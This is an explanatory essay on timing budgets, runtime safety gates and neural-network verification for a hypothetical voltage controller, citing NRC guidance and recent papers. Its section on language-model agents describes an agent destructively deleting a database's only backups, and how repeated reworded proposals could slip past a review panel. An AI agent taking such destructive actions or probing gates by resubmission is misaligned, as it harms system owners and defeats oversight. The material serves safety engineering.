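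The NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), or Branch Technical Position 7-21, describes how its staff should review timing in a nuclear plant. The NRC adopted the draft unchanged (*Instrumentation and Controls Guidance*, 2016), and its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* still listed that revision in August 2026. Applicants may depart from the guidance but must explain how their alternative meets the regulations.

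Reviewers start from the physical process, which sets the latest acceptable response time. The applicant then divides that time among the parts between sensor and actuator, including the converters and communication links, and leaves a margin. The applicant must identify any delay without a fixed limit, and any equipment that may halt, such as databases, disk drives and printers, and show that none of these can hold up a protective action. People independent of the designers choose the loads for the timing tests and must include some of the heaviest. The NRC wants analysis as well as tests, because tests rarely cover every case and analysis alone tends to predict delays that could never happen.

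Under the guidance, designers should avoid or specially justify several practices, including non-deterministic communications, non-deterministic computation and schedules that the computer sets as it runs. An ordinary hosted language model involves all three. The guidance doesn't bind a company that regulates voltage on a regional network, but the company can use its method.

### A deadline budget for the invented controller

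The hypothetical controller reads the voltage every 10 seconds. Each command has to take full effect before the next reading, so the deadline for the whole loop is 10 seconds. If the loop takes longer, the controller may repeat a correction it has already sent, as it did when the communications link was congested.

Suppose the utility gives the controller 50 readings from across the network and runs it on a small local computer. Its neural network has two layers of 64 units and one output, so each pass takes 50 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 7,360 multiplications. Each multiplication and the addition that follows take at most 5 microseconds together, so all of them take at most about 37 milliseconds. The rest of the program brings the total to 40 milliseconds, and a 15% allowance for hardware delays, the larger of Preckshot's figures, brings it to 46.

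The computer also runs other tasks. Suppose it filters measurements for 20 milliseconds out of every 100 and handles messages for 10 out of every 50, and both tasks can interrupt the neural network. In the worst case, all three start together. The filter then runs once and the message task twice before the network finishes, so the command is ready after 46 + 20 + 2 × 10 = 86 milliseconds.

The alternative is a remotely hosted language model that reads the same 50 values and writes a 100-token reply containing the command. The table's times per token come from Zhao and colleagues, and its other figures, in seconds, are assumptions.

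| Step | Small local network | Hosted model, standard | Hosted model, batch-invariant | Hosted model, CoRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and average the voltage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Send the readings to the controller | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Process the prompt | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compute or write the command | 0.1 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Return the command and check it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
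| Move the equipment | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **5.4** | **7.9** | **14.8** | **9.3** |
| Left from 10 seconds | 4.6 | 2.1 | −4.8 | 0.7 |

The standard hosted model meets the deadline, but its output is not repeatable. Batch-invariant kernels make the output repeatable but are far too slow. CoRun meets the deadline with 0.7 seconds to spare, which has to cover every delay the table leaves out. The hosted totals are also weaker evidence than the local one, because they rest on measured speeds and assumed typical delays rather than upper limits. They set no limit on the time a request spends waiting at a busy server or crossing a public network. If the model reasons at length before it answers and writes 1,000 tokens, generating those tokens alone takes 19.4 seconds at the standard speed.

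A dedicated server, a private link and a strict cap on reply length would make the hosted model more predictable, but it would still be an expensive way to calculate one number. A few extra seconds per request would hardly matter, however, for the California ISO's overnight outage reviews.

### What happens when the deadline passes

A broken component can make a computation late even when its time budget was set carefully, so the system needs a way to detect late answers, usually a watchdog timer. The NRC describes one that the software sets at the start of each cycle and resets at the end, and that raises an error if the cycle runs over. Such a timer on FirstEnergy's alarm program would probably have detected the endless loop within seconds or minutes.

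The utility also has to decide in advance what the equipment does next. One common answer is to hold the last value, which can mean either repeating the last command or leaving the equipment where it is. If the invented system repeats a command of +1, it behaves like the stuck controller and soon drives the voltage out of the band. If it leaves the equipment where it is (u = 0), only the disturbance moves the voltage, by at most 0.002 per step. The voltage then stays within the band for at least 25 steps, or 250 seconds, if it starts at 1.00, but it can leave the band in one step if it starts at 1.049.

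Handing over to a fallback controller is safer here. The fallback is a handwritten rule that can recover the voltage from anywhere in the band, and it needs only a local reading and a few instructions. If that reading is missing, the rule can't run, and the system can only leave its settings unchanged and call an operator before the remaining time, at most 250 seconds, runs out.

If a late command reaches the equipment after the fallback has acted, the two corrections add up. Each command should therefore carry the time of the reading it is based on, and the equipment should discard any command that arrives after the deadline.

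### Identical inputs and nearby inputs

Repeatable output makes faults much easier to investigate. If a command drives the voltage out of its band, engineers can feed the recorded readings to the same version of the system on the same hardware and get the same command again. They can then change one reading at a time to see which ones affected the command. GE's engineers could not do this when they investigated the FirstEnergy alarm fault.

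In service, though, the same combination of readings rarely recurs. If each of the controller's 50 readings varies among only three neighbouring values, there are 3⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 7 × 10²³, and the controller receives only about three million sets of readings a year. Nearly every input is therefore new, and a repeatable response to an old input doesn't establish what the controller will do with a new one.

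*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much the answers of an older model, GPT-4o mini, varied at temperature zero. The share of distinct answers was about 0.24 when the requests were identical and 0.57 when the wording changed slightly. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a reworded question can require a different answer. Perfectly repeatable software would remove only the variation among answers to identical requests.

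The NRC treats this as a general difference between analogue and digital equipment. If an analogue circuit behaves well at two nearby test points, engineers can usually infer that it behaves well between them. In digital equipment, a small error can cause unexpected behaviour at an isolated point, so the NRC does not accept sample tests as sufficient evidence for the whole range. A frozen network in the invented example could return 0 at a voltage of 1.033 and +1 at 1.034, which would raise the next voltage to at least 1.052. Engineers could replay 1.033 a million times without finding this. They would have to test every possible reading or, with 50 sensors and too many combinations to test, prove that the network behaves acceptably across the whole range.

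## Limiting what the controller can do

Proving that a network behaves acceptably across its whole range is hard, so engineers often leave the learned controller unproved and put a runtime gate between it and the equipment. The gate only has to determine whether a proposed action is safe, not find a good one, so it is often simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

Some fighter aircraft already carry such a gate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. The controller it overrode was a person, whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance. Gates also suit neural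 networks, because a sound gate doesn't depend on how the controller behind it works.

The table compares the main designs. The state is all the information about the equipment that the gate needs at that moment, such as the voltage.

| Design | Input | Decision rule | Output | Sound only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Proposed command | Is it within a constant range? | The command, cut to the range if necessary | Every command in the range is safe in every state |
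| Interlock | A measured condition | Has it reached its limit? | The command, a block or a shutdown | The sensor works and the blocked state is safe |
| Simplex | State and proposed command | Could the fallback controller recover from the state that follows? | The command, or the fallback's command | The fallback can recover from every state the gate allows |
| Shield | State and an action from a list | Is the action allowed in this state? | The action, or an allowed substitute | The model covers everything that can happen next, and some action is always allowed |
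| Barrier filter | State and proposed command | Does the command use up the safety margin too fast? | The nearest command that does not | The equipment can always carry out such a command |

### Fixed limits and interlocks

The invented voltage controller's command u is already limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer tightens this to ±0.1. A controller stuck at the upper limit then raises the voltage by at most 0.004 per step, half from the command and half from the disturbance. It needs at least 13 commands, instead of three, to take the voltage from 1.00 past 1.05. This gives an operator more time, but the voltage can still leave the band, and the controller is now barely strong enough to cancel the worst disturbance.

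The safe commands depend on the voltage, so no fixed range of commands solves this problem. Only commands of −0.1 or lower are sure to keep the voltage within the band when it is at 1.05, and only commands of +0.1 or higher when it is at 0.95.

An interlock does respond to the state, as when it keeps a lift's doors shut while the car is moving. Suppose the meter in the invented network can be wrong by up to 0.005 either way, and an interlock blocks every command to raise the voltage when the reading is above 1.023. At the highest reading that still allows a raise, the true voltage is at most 1.028, and no single command can take it from there past the upper limit. But blocking a command leaves the equipment where it is, and if the voltage is already 1.05, the next disturbance can push it above the limit, so something also has to bring the voltage down.

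### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture supplies that missing part by pairing the untrusted controller with a simple fallback controller. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. An early use was testing new controllers on live equipment.

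*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a protected interface prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The complete system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is full of errors.

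Control is harder because there is usually no quick way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the fallback could still recover from the state a command would produce. If it could, the gate can pass the command without knowing whether it was a good one. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under Sha's condition, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle.

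This requires a stricter idea of safety than staying within limits at the moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains states from which a given controller can stay within the limits from then on. For a vehicle that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the highest safe speed in metres per second is √(2s), where s is the distance to the obstacle in metres. A train with that braking rate, 200 metres from a red signal, is safe only at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) or less.

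At each step, a Simplex gate predicts the state that the proposed command would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the gate passes the command. Otherwise, it uses the fallback's command. If the system starts in the safe set and the predictions are right, it stays there indefinitely, because the gate passes only commands that keep it there and the safe set is defined so that the fallback's commands do too.

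Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but for complicated systems this is often intractable or produces a set much smaller than the real one. Alternatively, the gate can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it reaches a small region already known to be safe. This is easier to set up, but errors grow with the length of the forecast. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule afresh for each application. Recovery also has to be quick enough, and Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods of designing the fallback because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

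In the invented network, the fallback is the handwritten rule, which acts only when the meter reads below 0.97 or above 1.03. It can always bring the voltage down because a full push is ten times as strong as the worst disturbance. It also tolerates the meter's error. If the reading is 1.03 or lower, the true voltage is at most 1.035, and one step without correction can raise it to at most 1.037. If the reading is above 1.03, the true voltage is above 1.025, so a full push can't take it below 1.003. The same reasoning applies at the low end of the range.

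The disadvantage of switching is that it is abrupt. Suppose the learned controller keeps requesting +0.6, the meter is accurate, and the network has no disturbances. The gate must still allow for meter error and disturbances, so it rejects the request at any reading above 1.031 and sends −1 instead. The voltage drops, the next request passes, and the cycle begins again. Over time the gate rejects three of every eight requests, and the equipment swings back and forth, wearing out the switches the utility wanted to spare. The gate could instead leave the fallback in charge until an operator resets it, but the utility would lose the benefit of the learned controller until then.

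### Barrier conditions and the worked gate

A control barrier function avoids this swinging by changing the command only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin itself does. At the boundary it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the request.

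The invented controller acts in steps, so it needs a version of the condition for steps:

h(next V) ≥ (1 − γ) h(V)

Here γ is the largest fraction of the margin that a single step may use (0 < γ ≤ 1). For the upper limit, the margin is h = 1.05 − V. With γ = 1, a step may use the whole margin, so the condition requires only that the next voltage not exceed 1.05.

Suppose the meter reads 1.04 and the learned controller requests 0.6. The true voltage could be as high as 1.045, and the disturbance could add 0.002. The largest safe command is therefore

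u = (1.05 − 1.045 − 0.002) / 0.02 = 0.15

The gate cuts the request from 0.6 to 0.15, which keeps the next voltage at or below 1.05. The original request could have raised it to 1.059. A Simplex gate would have sent −1 in the same situation. If the controller keeps requesting 0.6 in calm conditions, the barrier filter brings the voltage to 1.043 and holds it steady there.

With γ = 0.5, a step may use only half the margin. The worst-case margin of 0.005 must then stay at or above 0.0025, and the largest safe command falls to (0.0025 − 0.002) / 0.02 = 0.025. A lower γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, but it also restricts the controller more often. More accurate meters permit larger commands. With γ = 1 and an error of at most 0.001, the gate could allow a command of 0.35 at the same reading.

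A barrier filter is sound only if some command satisfies the condition whenever the system is in the safe set. Here one always does, even at the highest reading the meter can give while the true voltage is in the band. That reading is 1.055, and the gate then allows commands of −0.6 or lower, which the equipment can carry out. But a real network has many voltages, and their limits can conflict. Suppose one command moves the voltages at two places equally, and accurate meters there read 1.049 and 0.951. The first place needs a command of −0.05 or lower, and the second needs +0.05 or higher. No command protects both, so the utility needs either separate equipment for each place or a gate that prevents the network from reaching such a state.

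The gate for the invented network is simple enough to test in full. Readings from 0.945 to 1.055 in steps of 0.001 and commands in steps of 0.01 give 111 × 201 = 22,311 combinations, which a computer can try in moments. Engineers can run this test without knowing anything about the neural network's weights.

These tests don't cover a fault in the gate's inputs. If the meter sticks at 1.00, the gate will pass a full raise at every step. Auto GCAS has the same weakness, since a failed navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Its designers therefore added checks that block the manoeuvre when a supporting system fails. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that readings are plausible and that each component keeps sending a regular signal. Sha adds that faults in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt or delay the gate or the fallback.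 This is a reason to run both on a separate processor.

### When the equipment has no range left

The fallback in the invented network can bring the voltage down as long as the equipment can respond. But a transformer has a lowest tap, and a utility has a limited number of reactors to switch in. Suppose all the equipment is at the end of its range and the voltage is 1.043. The fallback commands −1, but the equipment can't respond. If the disturbance adds 0.002 at each step, the voltage passes 1.05 on the fourth step, even though the gate's arithmetic and the fallback's logic are both correct.

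The learned controller can cause this without breaking any voltage limit. It might hold the voltage near 0.97 while demand falls, using up the downward range with commands that all pass the gate. The state that the gate checks therefore has to include the remaining range. Cancelling the worst disturbance takes 0.1 of downward range per step, so a reserve of 3, enough for three full pushes, lasts 30 steps, or five minutes, if the disturbance never reverses. The gate should refuse commands that would leave less range than the utility needs to bring in slower equipment or an operator.

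Physical damage raises the same problem, but less predictably. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that an equipment failure can change how the system responds, so that a fallback designed for the undamaged system no longer works. They add a monitor that estimates the change and a fallback designed to tolerate it, though no design can restore strength the equipment has lost.

### A shield on a simulated power grid

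Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, where the controller often chooses from a list of actions, such as which line to switch. For a small system, engineers can work out the allowed actions in advance. They start with the set of all states that break no limit, then remove any state in which no action is certain to lead to a state in the set. They repeat this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

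A power grid has too many states for this, so a shield usually simulates each proposed action instead. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested such a shield in the grid simulator Grid2Op. The controller can disconnect a single line or do nothing. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead, and if any line would carry more than 98% of its thermal limit, it replaces the action with doing nothing.

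Malik trained an ordinary controller, which selects grid actions directly, and a two-level one, which first chooses a broader goal for the network's layout. In the main test, Malik forced a line out of service on a small grid. The results are averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps. A peak loading of 1 means a line reached its thermal limit.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
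|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary controller's survival time. But the middle row contradicts Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety regardless of the controller's quality, since lines still reached 114% of their limit on average with the shield set to 98%. This is probably because doing nothing after a veto isn't always safe. After an outage, the remaining lines may already be overloaded or getting there, and blocking an action does not relieve them. The shield also looks only one step ahead, so it can allow an action that leaves no good options later.

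The two-level controller did much better, with only one veto in every four runs. Malik didn't report an outage test of this controller without the shield, so the shield's contribution to that result is unknown. A test on a larger grid that the controllers had not seen in training was too easy to show whether a shield or filter was needed. Even the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without a shield, with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level controller with a barrier-style filter.

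The results also come entirely from simulation, where the shield forecasts with the same model that simulates the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable approximation. Any error in that approximation would weaken the shield further.

### Repeated attempts and uncertain readings

Some gates judge each action with a statistical test that is occasionally wrong. This creates a problem when the controller can try again after a refusal, as many modern planning systems do. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that wrongly admits 5% of bad actions. If a controller submits k bad actions in turn and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

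1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a gate wrongly approves 5% of bad actions and its errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. A controller can get a bad action through without being malicious if it keeps trying. The probability stays at 5% if the gate makes the same error on every action, and it can be higher than with independent errors if errors on different actions tend not to coincide. The utility therefore can't use the 5% measured on single actions to determine how often the complete system will let a bad action through.

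Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify the whole set of allowed actions at once, with at most a 5% chance that the set contains any bad action. The chance of admitting a bad action in a single decision then can't exceed 5%, however many times the controller tries and however it chooses. They prove that limiting the chance for the whole set in this way is necessary and sufficient for the limit on admitting bad actions to hold for every possible controller. The invented gate already certifies a whole set. At a reading of 1.04 it certifies every command from −1 to 0.15, and a controller that requests 0.6 fifty times gets the same answer each time.

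The guarantee also requires that the controller have no way to reach the equipment without passing the check. A maintenance connection that accepts commands directly would break the guarantee. A rule that waives the check when the controller reports high confidence would also break it, because a faulty controller could report high confidence every time.

Wan and colleagues put the chance of any violation over a longer period at no more than the sum of three risks: that the estimate of the state is ever wrong, that the gate calculates the allowed set wrongly, and that the design-time safety argument fails. If the gate uses fixed arithmetic with no random element, the second risk is zero. They therefore recommend confining statistics to the estimate of the state, where the risk of error grows with the number of sensors and time steps. If each of 50 sensors independently has a 95% chance of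 being within its stated error, the chance that all of them are is only about 8%. A one-in-a-million chance of error at each step allows a total risk of up to 0.9% in a day of 8,640 steps.

When a controller can't tell two states apart, the gate faces a limit that no algorithm removes. Suppose a line may be in or out of service and its status signal has failed. A certain command is safe with the line in service and dangerous without it. Let a be the chance that the gate admits a dangerous command when the line is out, and b the chance that it refuses the safe command when the line is in. Let c, from 0 to 1, measure how differently the sensors behave in the two cases. Wan and colleagues prove that

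a + b + c ≥ 1

If the sensors behave identically in both states, c is 0, and a gate that keeps a at 1% has to refuse the useful command at least 99% of the time. If c is 0.2, the minimum is still 79%. The utility can repair the signal, show in advance that one of the states can't occur, or restrict the controller to commands that are safe in both. The hypothetical gate does the last of these by treating a voltage reading of 1.04 as 1.045.

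Wan and colleagues conclude that a utility could retrain or replace the controller without a new safety argument, as long as the gate and fallback stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious and say that a gate should not replace all confidence in the controller. The mathematics supports the first view, but the second has a practical basis. A poor controller that always requests +0.6 holds the invented voltage close to its limit all day, so the voltage leaves the band if the disturbance is ever 0.010 instead of 0.002. With a good controller that holds the voltage near 1.00, the same disturbance would not push it out of the band. Frequent interventions are therefore a warning sign even when they all succeed.

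### Gates for language-model agents

The gates described so far depend on a formula or simulation that defines a bad action. An agent built on a language model can propose actions that no such definition covers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to free disk space. The agent finds a backup folder named "active", mistakes the contents for backups still being made, and deletes the database's only restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a rule that checks only its form would let it through.

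He and Yu's gate sends each proposal to a panel of two, four or seven other language models for review, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a proposal. None of them has access to the equipment. The gate carries out a change only if it has valid signed votes for that exact proposal and the current state of the system.

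The researchers tested the gate on invented changes to cloud computing systems. A set of fixed rules approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes, and a single model reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5%. The mixed panel approved 0.3% and wrongly rejected 3.1% of the safe changes. The panel's diversity mattered more than its size, since a panel built from a single model approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes. When the researchers simulated reviewers that all fail together, the share of unsafe changes the mixed panel approved rose to 8.4%.

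This is a large improvement, but He and Yu can only estimate whether the votes are right. They can prove that no change goes ahead without the required votes, provided that nobody has compromised the gate or its keys. The 0.3% also applies to one proposal at a time. If an agent submitted 100 reworded versions of an unsafe proposal and the panel's errors were independent, the chance of the panel approving at least one would be about 26%. A utility that uses such a panel should count and limit resubmissions.

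Speed is another obstacle. The typical review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, but each reviewer had up to 20 seconds to answer, twice as long as the invented controller's whole cycle. He and Yu didn't test the method on physical infrastructure.

Other researchers would keep language models further from the controls. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that large general-purpose models help interpret situations and draft plans, while a monitor and a verified safe controller run beneath them in a Simplex arrangement. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a company's system in which learned models propose actions, fixed rules can block them, and validated physical models make the final decision. They reject a model's own confidence as a check because a model can be confident and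 wrong in conditions it was not trained on. Their strongest results are in aircraft simulation and tracking objects in orbit, and the nuclear reactor version is still only planned.

The practical course for a utility is to make an agent express its proposals in terms that conventional software can check. If the agent proposes a voltage command, the barrier gate can check it like any other number. If it proposes a switching plan, power-flow software can calculate the consequences. A panel of models is then needed only for questions this software can't settle, such as whether a maintenance request makes sense, and a person usually has time to review those too.

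### When shutting down is not safe

A gate needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an action. A car or a delivery drone can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so engineers give it a circle to fly in clear airspace. The machines behind essential services can stop too, and stopping often protects them, but people still need what they supply. Shutting down a pump to protect its bearings, for example, can leave a hospital without water.

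Protective shutdowns can also spread, because each one leaves more work for the remaining equipment. Chubu warns about a chain of generator disconnections of this kind, and the health checks that removed working equipment during the AWS failure are another example. In both cases, each device or program follows a rule that makes sense for one machine.

Wan and colleagues assume that the fallback is safe, so in their inequality, wrongly refusing an action only makes the system less useful. When the fallback is a shutdown, a wrong refusal can injure people. The utility then has to weigh two kinds of harm, because a stricter gate reduces the harm from wrongly allowed actions but increases the harm from wrong refusals.

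The designers of Auto GCAS faced a milder version of this conflict. They ranked their requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last even though it was the system's purpose. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so the designers had it wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. Lift designers can accept many false alarms, because doors that reopen for no reason are only a nuisance compared with the danger of doors closing on someone.

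A utility can reduce the conflict by separating the limit for good service from the limit for damage. In the invented network, the band ends at 1.05. Suppose equipment is at risk only above 1.10, and an interlock disconnects the district at that level. If the fallback runs out of range at 1.05, the worst disturbance takes at least 25 steps, or 250 seconds, to raise the voltage to 1.10. In that time, operators can bring in other equipment or accept slightly high voltage for a while. If the interlock acted at 1.05, the same fault would black out the district immediately.

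The utility may also be able to disconnect part of the load and keep the rest supplied. Engineers can calculate how much load to disconnect, but the utility and its regulator should decide in advance which customers lose power first, since nobody will have time to decide well during the fault. Above 1.10, disconnecting the whole district is still the right action, because a burnt-out transformer could leave the same households without power for far longer.

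## Proving properties of the learned controller

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every combination of readings from 50 sensors, because it deals with a whole range of readings at once. Engineers can now prove useful properties of small neural networks, including bounded behaviour, but each proof applies only to one set of frozen weights and to a stated model of the equipment.

### Properties, input ranges and verdicts

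Engineers give a verification tool the network, a range of input readings, and a property, which is a condition the output must meet for every input in that range. The tool then proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or runs out of time without doing either.

The frozen network described earlier passed tests that stopped at a voltage of 1.03, but it returned +1 at 1.045. An engineer could instead use a verifier to check whether every voltage from 0.95 to 1.05 leads to a next voltage in the same band. The verifier could return 1.045 as a counterexample, which the engineer could confirm by running the network once.

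A smaller network shows how the tools work. Let x be the amount by which the voltage is below nominal, so x = 1 − V. The network has two units of a common type called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

u = ReLU(40x + 1) − ReLU(40x)

The property to prove is that u is never negative for x from 0 to 0.05, which means the controller never lowers a voltage that is already low. Over this range neither ReLU changes its input, so u = 40x + 1 − 40x = 1 and the property holds. In a network with hundreds of units the terms don't cancel this neatly, so a tool has to calculate bounds.

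The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here 40x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and 40x lies between 0 and 2, so the method bounds their difference between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. The true output is inside this range, but the range is too wide to prove the property. The lower bound combines the first term at x = 0 with the second at x = 0.05, although x can't be both.

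Carrying bounds through the network layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and computes bounds for each one, a method called branch-and-bound. In one half of the range, where x runs from 0 to 0.025, the first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so u lies between 0 and 2. The other half gives the same result, which proves the property. Stricter properties need more pieces. With n equal pieces the bounds are 1 − 2/n and 1 + 2/n, so proving that u is at least 0.9 takes 20 pieces.

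Better tools keep each bound as a formula in x. In this example the 40x terms then cancel, and the tool gets exactly 1 without cutting anything. The difficulty returns when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, because its output is then a bent line that the tool has to enclose between straight ones. The tool can remove the bend by treating the two signs as separate cases.

The number of cases grows quickly. The local network with 50 readings and two layers of 64 units has 128 ReLUs, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations of signs. Cutting each of its 50 input ranges in half would make about 10¹⁵ pieces. Tools avoid most of this work because many units keep the same sign throughout the input range, and the bounds often settle many cases at once. A wider input range leaves more signs undecided, so it can require as much computation as a bigger network.

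### From one decision to the closed loop

The small network has the property it was checked for, but it is a bad controller. When the voltage is above nominal, its command falls to 0 and never goes negative. If the voltage starts at 1.00 and the worst disturbance occurs at every step, it rises to 1.022, then to 1.0264, and then by 0.002 per step. It passes 1.05 on the fourteenth step, after 140 seconds.

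Different weights give a controller that pushes both ways:

u = ReLU(40x + 1) − ReLU(40x − 1) − 1

This equals 40x when the voltage is within 0.025 of nominal, and a full push back beyond that. Engineers prove properties of the controller's behaviour over time using reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could be in after each step. The analysis passes a range of voltages through the network to get a range of commands, then applies the plant model, the equation for how the equipment responds, to get the next range of voltages. The table compares the range given by interval arithmetic with the true range, for starting voltages between 0.99 and 1.01.

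| Step | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 to 1.020 | 0.996 to 1.004 |
| 2 | 0.962 to 1.038 | 0.997 to 1.003 |
| 3 | 0.930 to 1.070 | 0.997 to 1.003 |

The controller is steadying the voltage, but by the third step the calculation can't rule out a violation. Interval arithmetic pairs the highest voltage with the highest command, even though this controller always lowers a high voltage. Each step also starts from the previous step's exaggerated range. Practical tools instead use shapes that record how the quantities vary together. Zheng and colleagues cite one such analysis, which verified safety properties of an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning.

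Engineers can sometimes avoid following the steps by proving that every voltage in the band leads to another voltage in the band. For the second controller, interval arithmetic can prove this if the tool cuts the band into four equal pieces and then cuts the lowest one in half. Between 1.025 and 1.05, the command is exactly −1, so the next voltage is between 1.003 and 1.032. Between 1.00 and 1.025, the command is between −1 and 0, so the next voltage is between 0.978 and 1.027. Between 0.975 and 1.00, the command is between 0 and 1, so the next voltage is between 0.973 and 1.022. Between 0.95 and 0.975, the true command is 1, but interval arithmetic can only show that it is between 0 and 2, which would allow a next voltage of 0.948, below the band. In each half of that piece, the bounds narrow to 0.5 and 1.5, so the next voltage is between 0.958 and 1.007.

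Such a safe set is harder to find in a real system. Researchers often train a second neural network to describe it, then verify the two networks together with the plant model.

### The scale now within reach

An annual competition tests these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that ran on rented cloud machines of similar cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025, when eight teams competed, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

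One long-standing set of verification problems uses neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. When researchers first verified these networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Two groups of problems are closer to closed-loop control. The first involves checking whether a system stays within a safe set from every starting state in a bounded region, and the winner settled all 12 problems. The second concerns the stability of a controller for a simplified drone, and the winner settled all 80 problems. These systems have only two to six state variables, far fewer than a regional grid.

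The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights, but each proof covers only changes to the pixels of one picture. It settled 38 of 60 problems on a set of much smaller networks, where the problems were chosen partly for their difficulty. The local voltage controller has fewer units than the aircraft networks but ten times as many inputs. Tools of this kind could probably verify it around a given operating point, but they might still be unable to produce a proof covering every combination of 50 voltages in the band.

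The verifiers can be wrong too. The competition recorded one incorrect result for the winner, 94 for fourth-placed NeuralSAT and 58 for another established tool. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a claimed proof counts unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On one set of image problems, the tool that came tenth overall received credit for proving all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. This may be a real strength, or a bug that went undetected because the set contains few counterexamples that could expose it.

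A utility should therefore run at least two independent verifiers. It would be even better if the verifier wrote out a proof that a small separate program could check, which the organisers hope to require eventually. Such checks matter more as AI writes the verifiers. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, came from two months' work with an AI coding assistant and settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

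Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the installed computer rounds. Proving a slightly stricter limit allows for the rounding error. If rounding changes u by 0.0001, the next voltage changes by two millionths of nominal, so a proof that the voltage stays below 1.049 is enough to show that it stays below 1.05 on the installed computer.

### Neural networks for power grids

Grid researchers took up verification because neural networks are fast. On a test grid with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), a conventional security analysis took 0.22 seconds per operating point and a neural network took 70 microseconds. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) built what they believed was the first framework for proving how such networks behave. Their networks label an operating point safe if the grid would stay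 within its limits after losing any one line on a given list. In the 14-bus case, the grid also had to remain stable.

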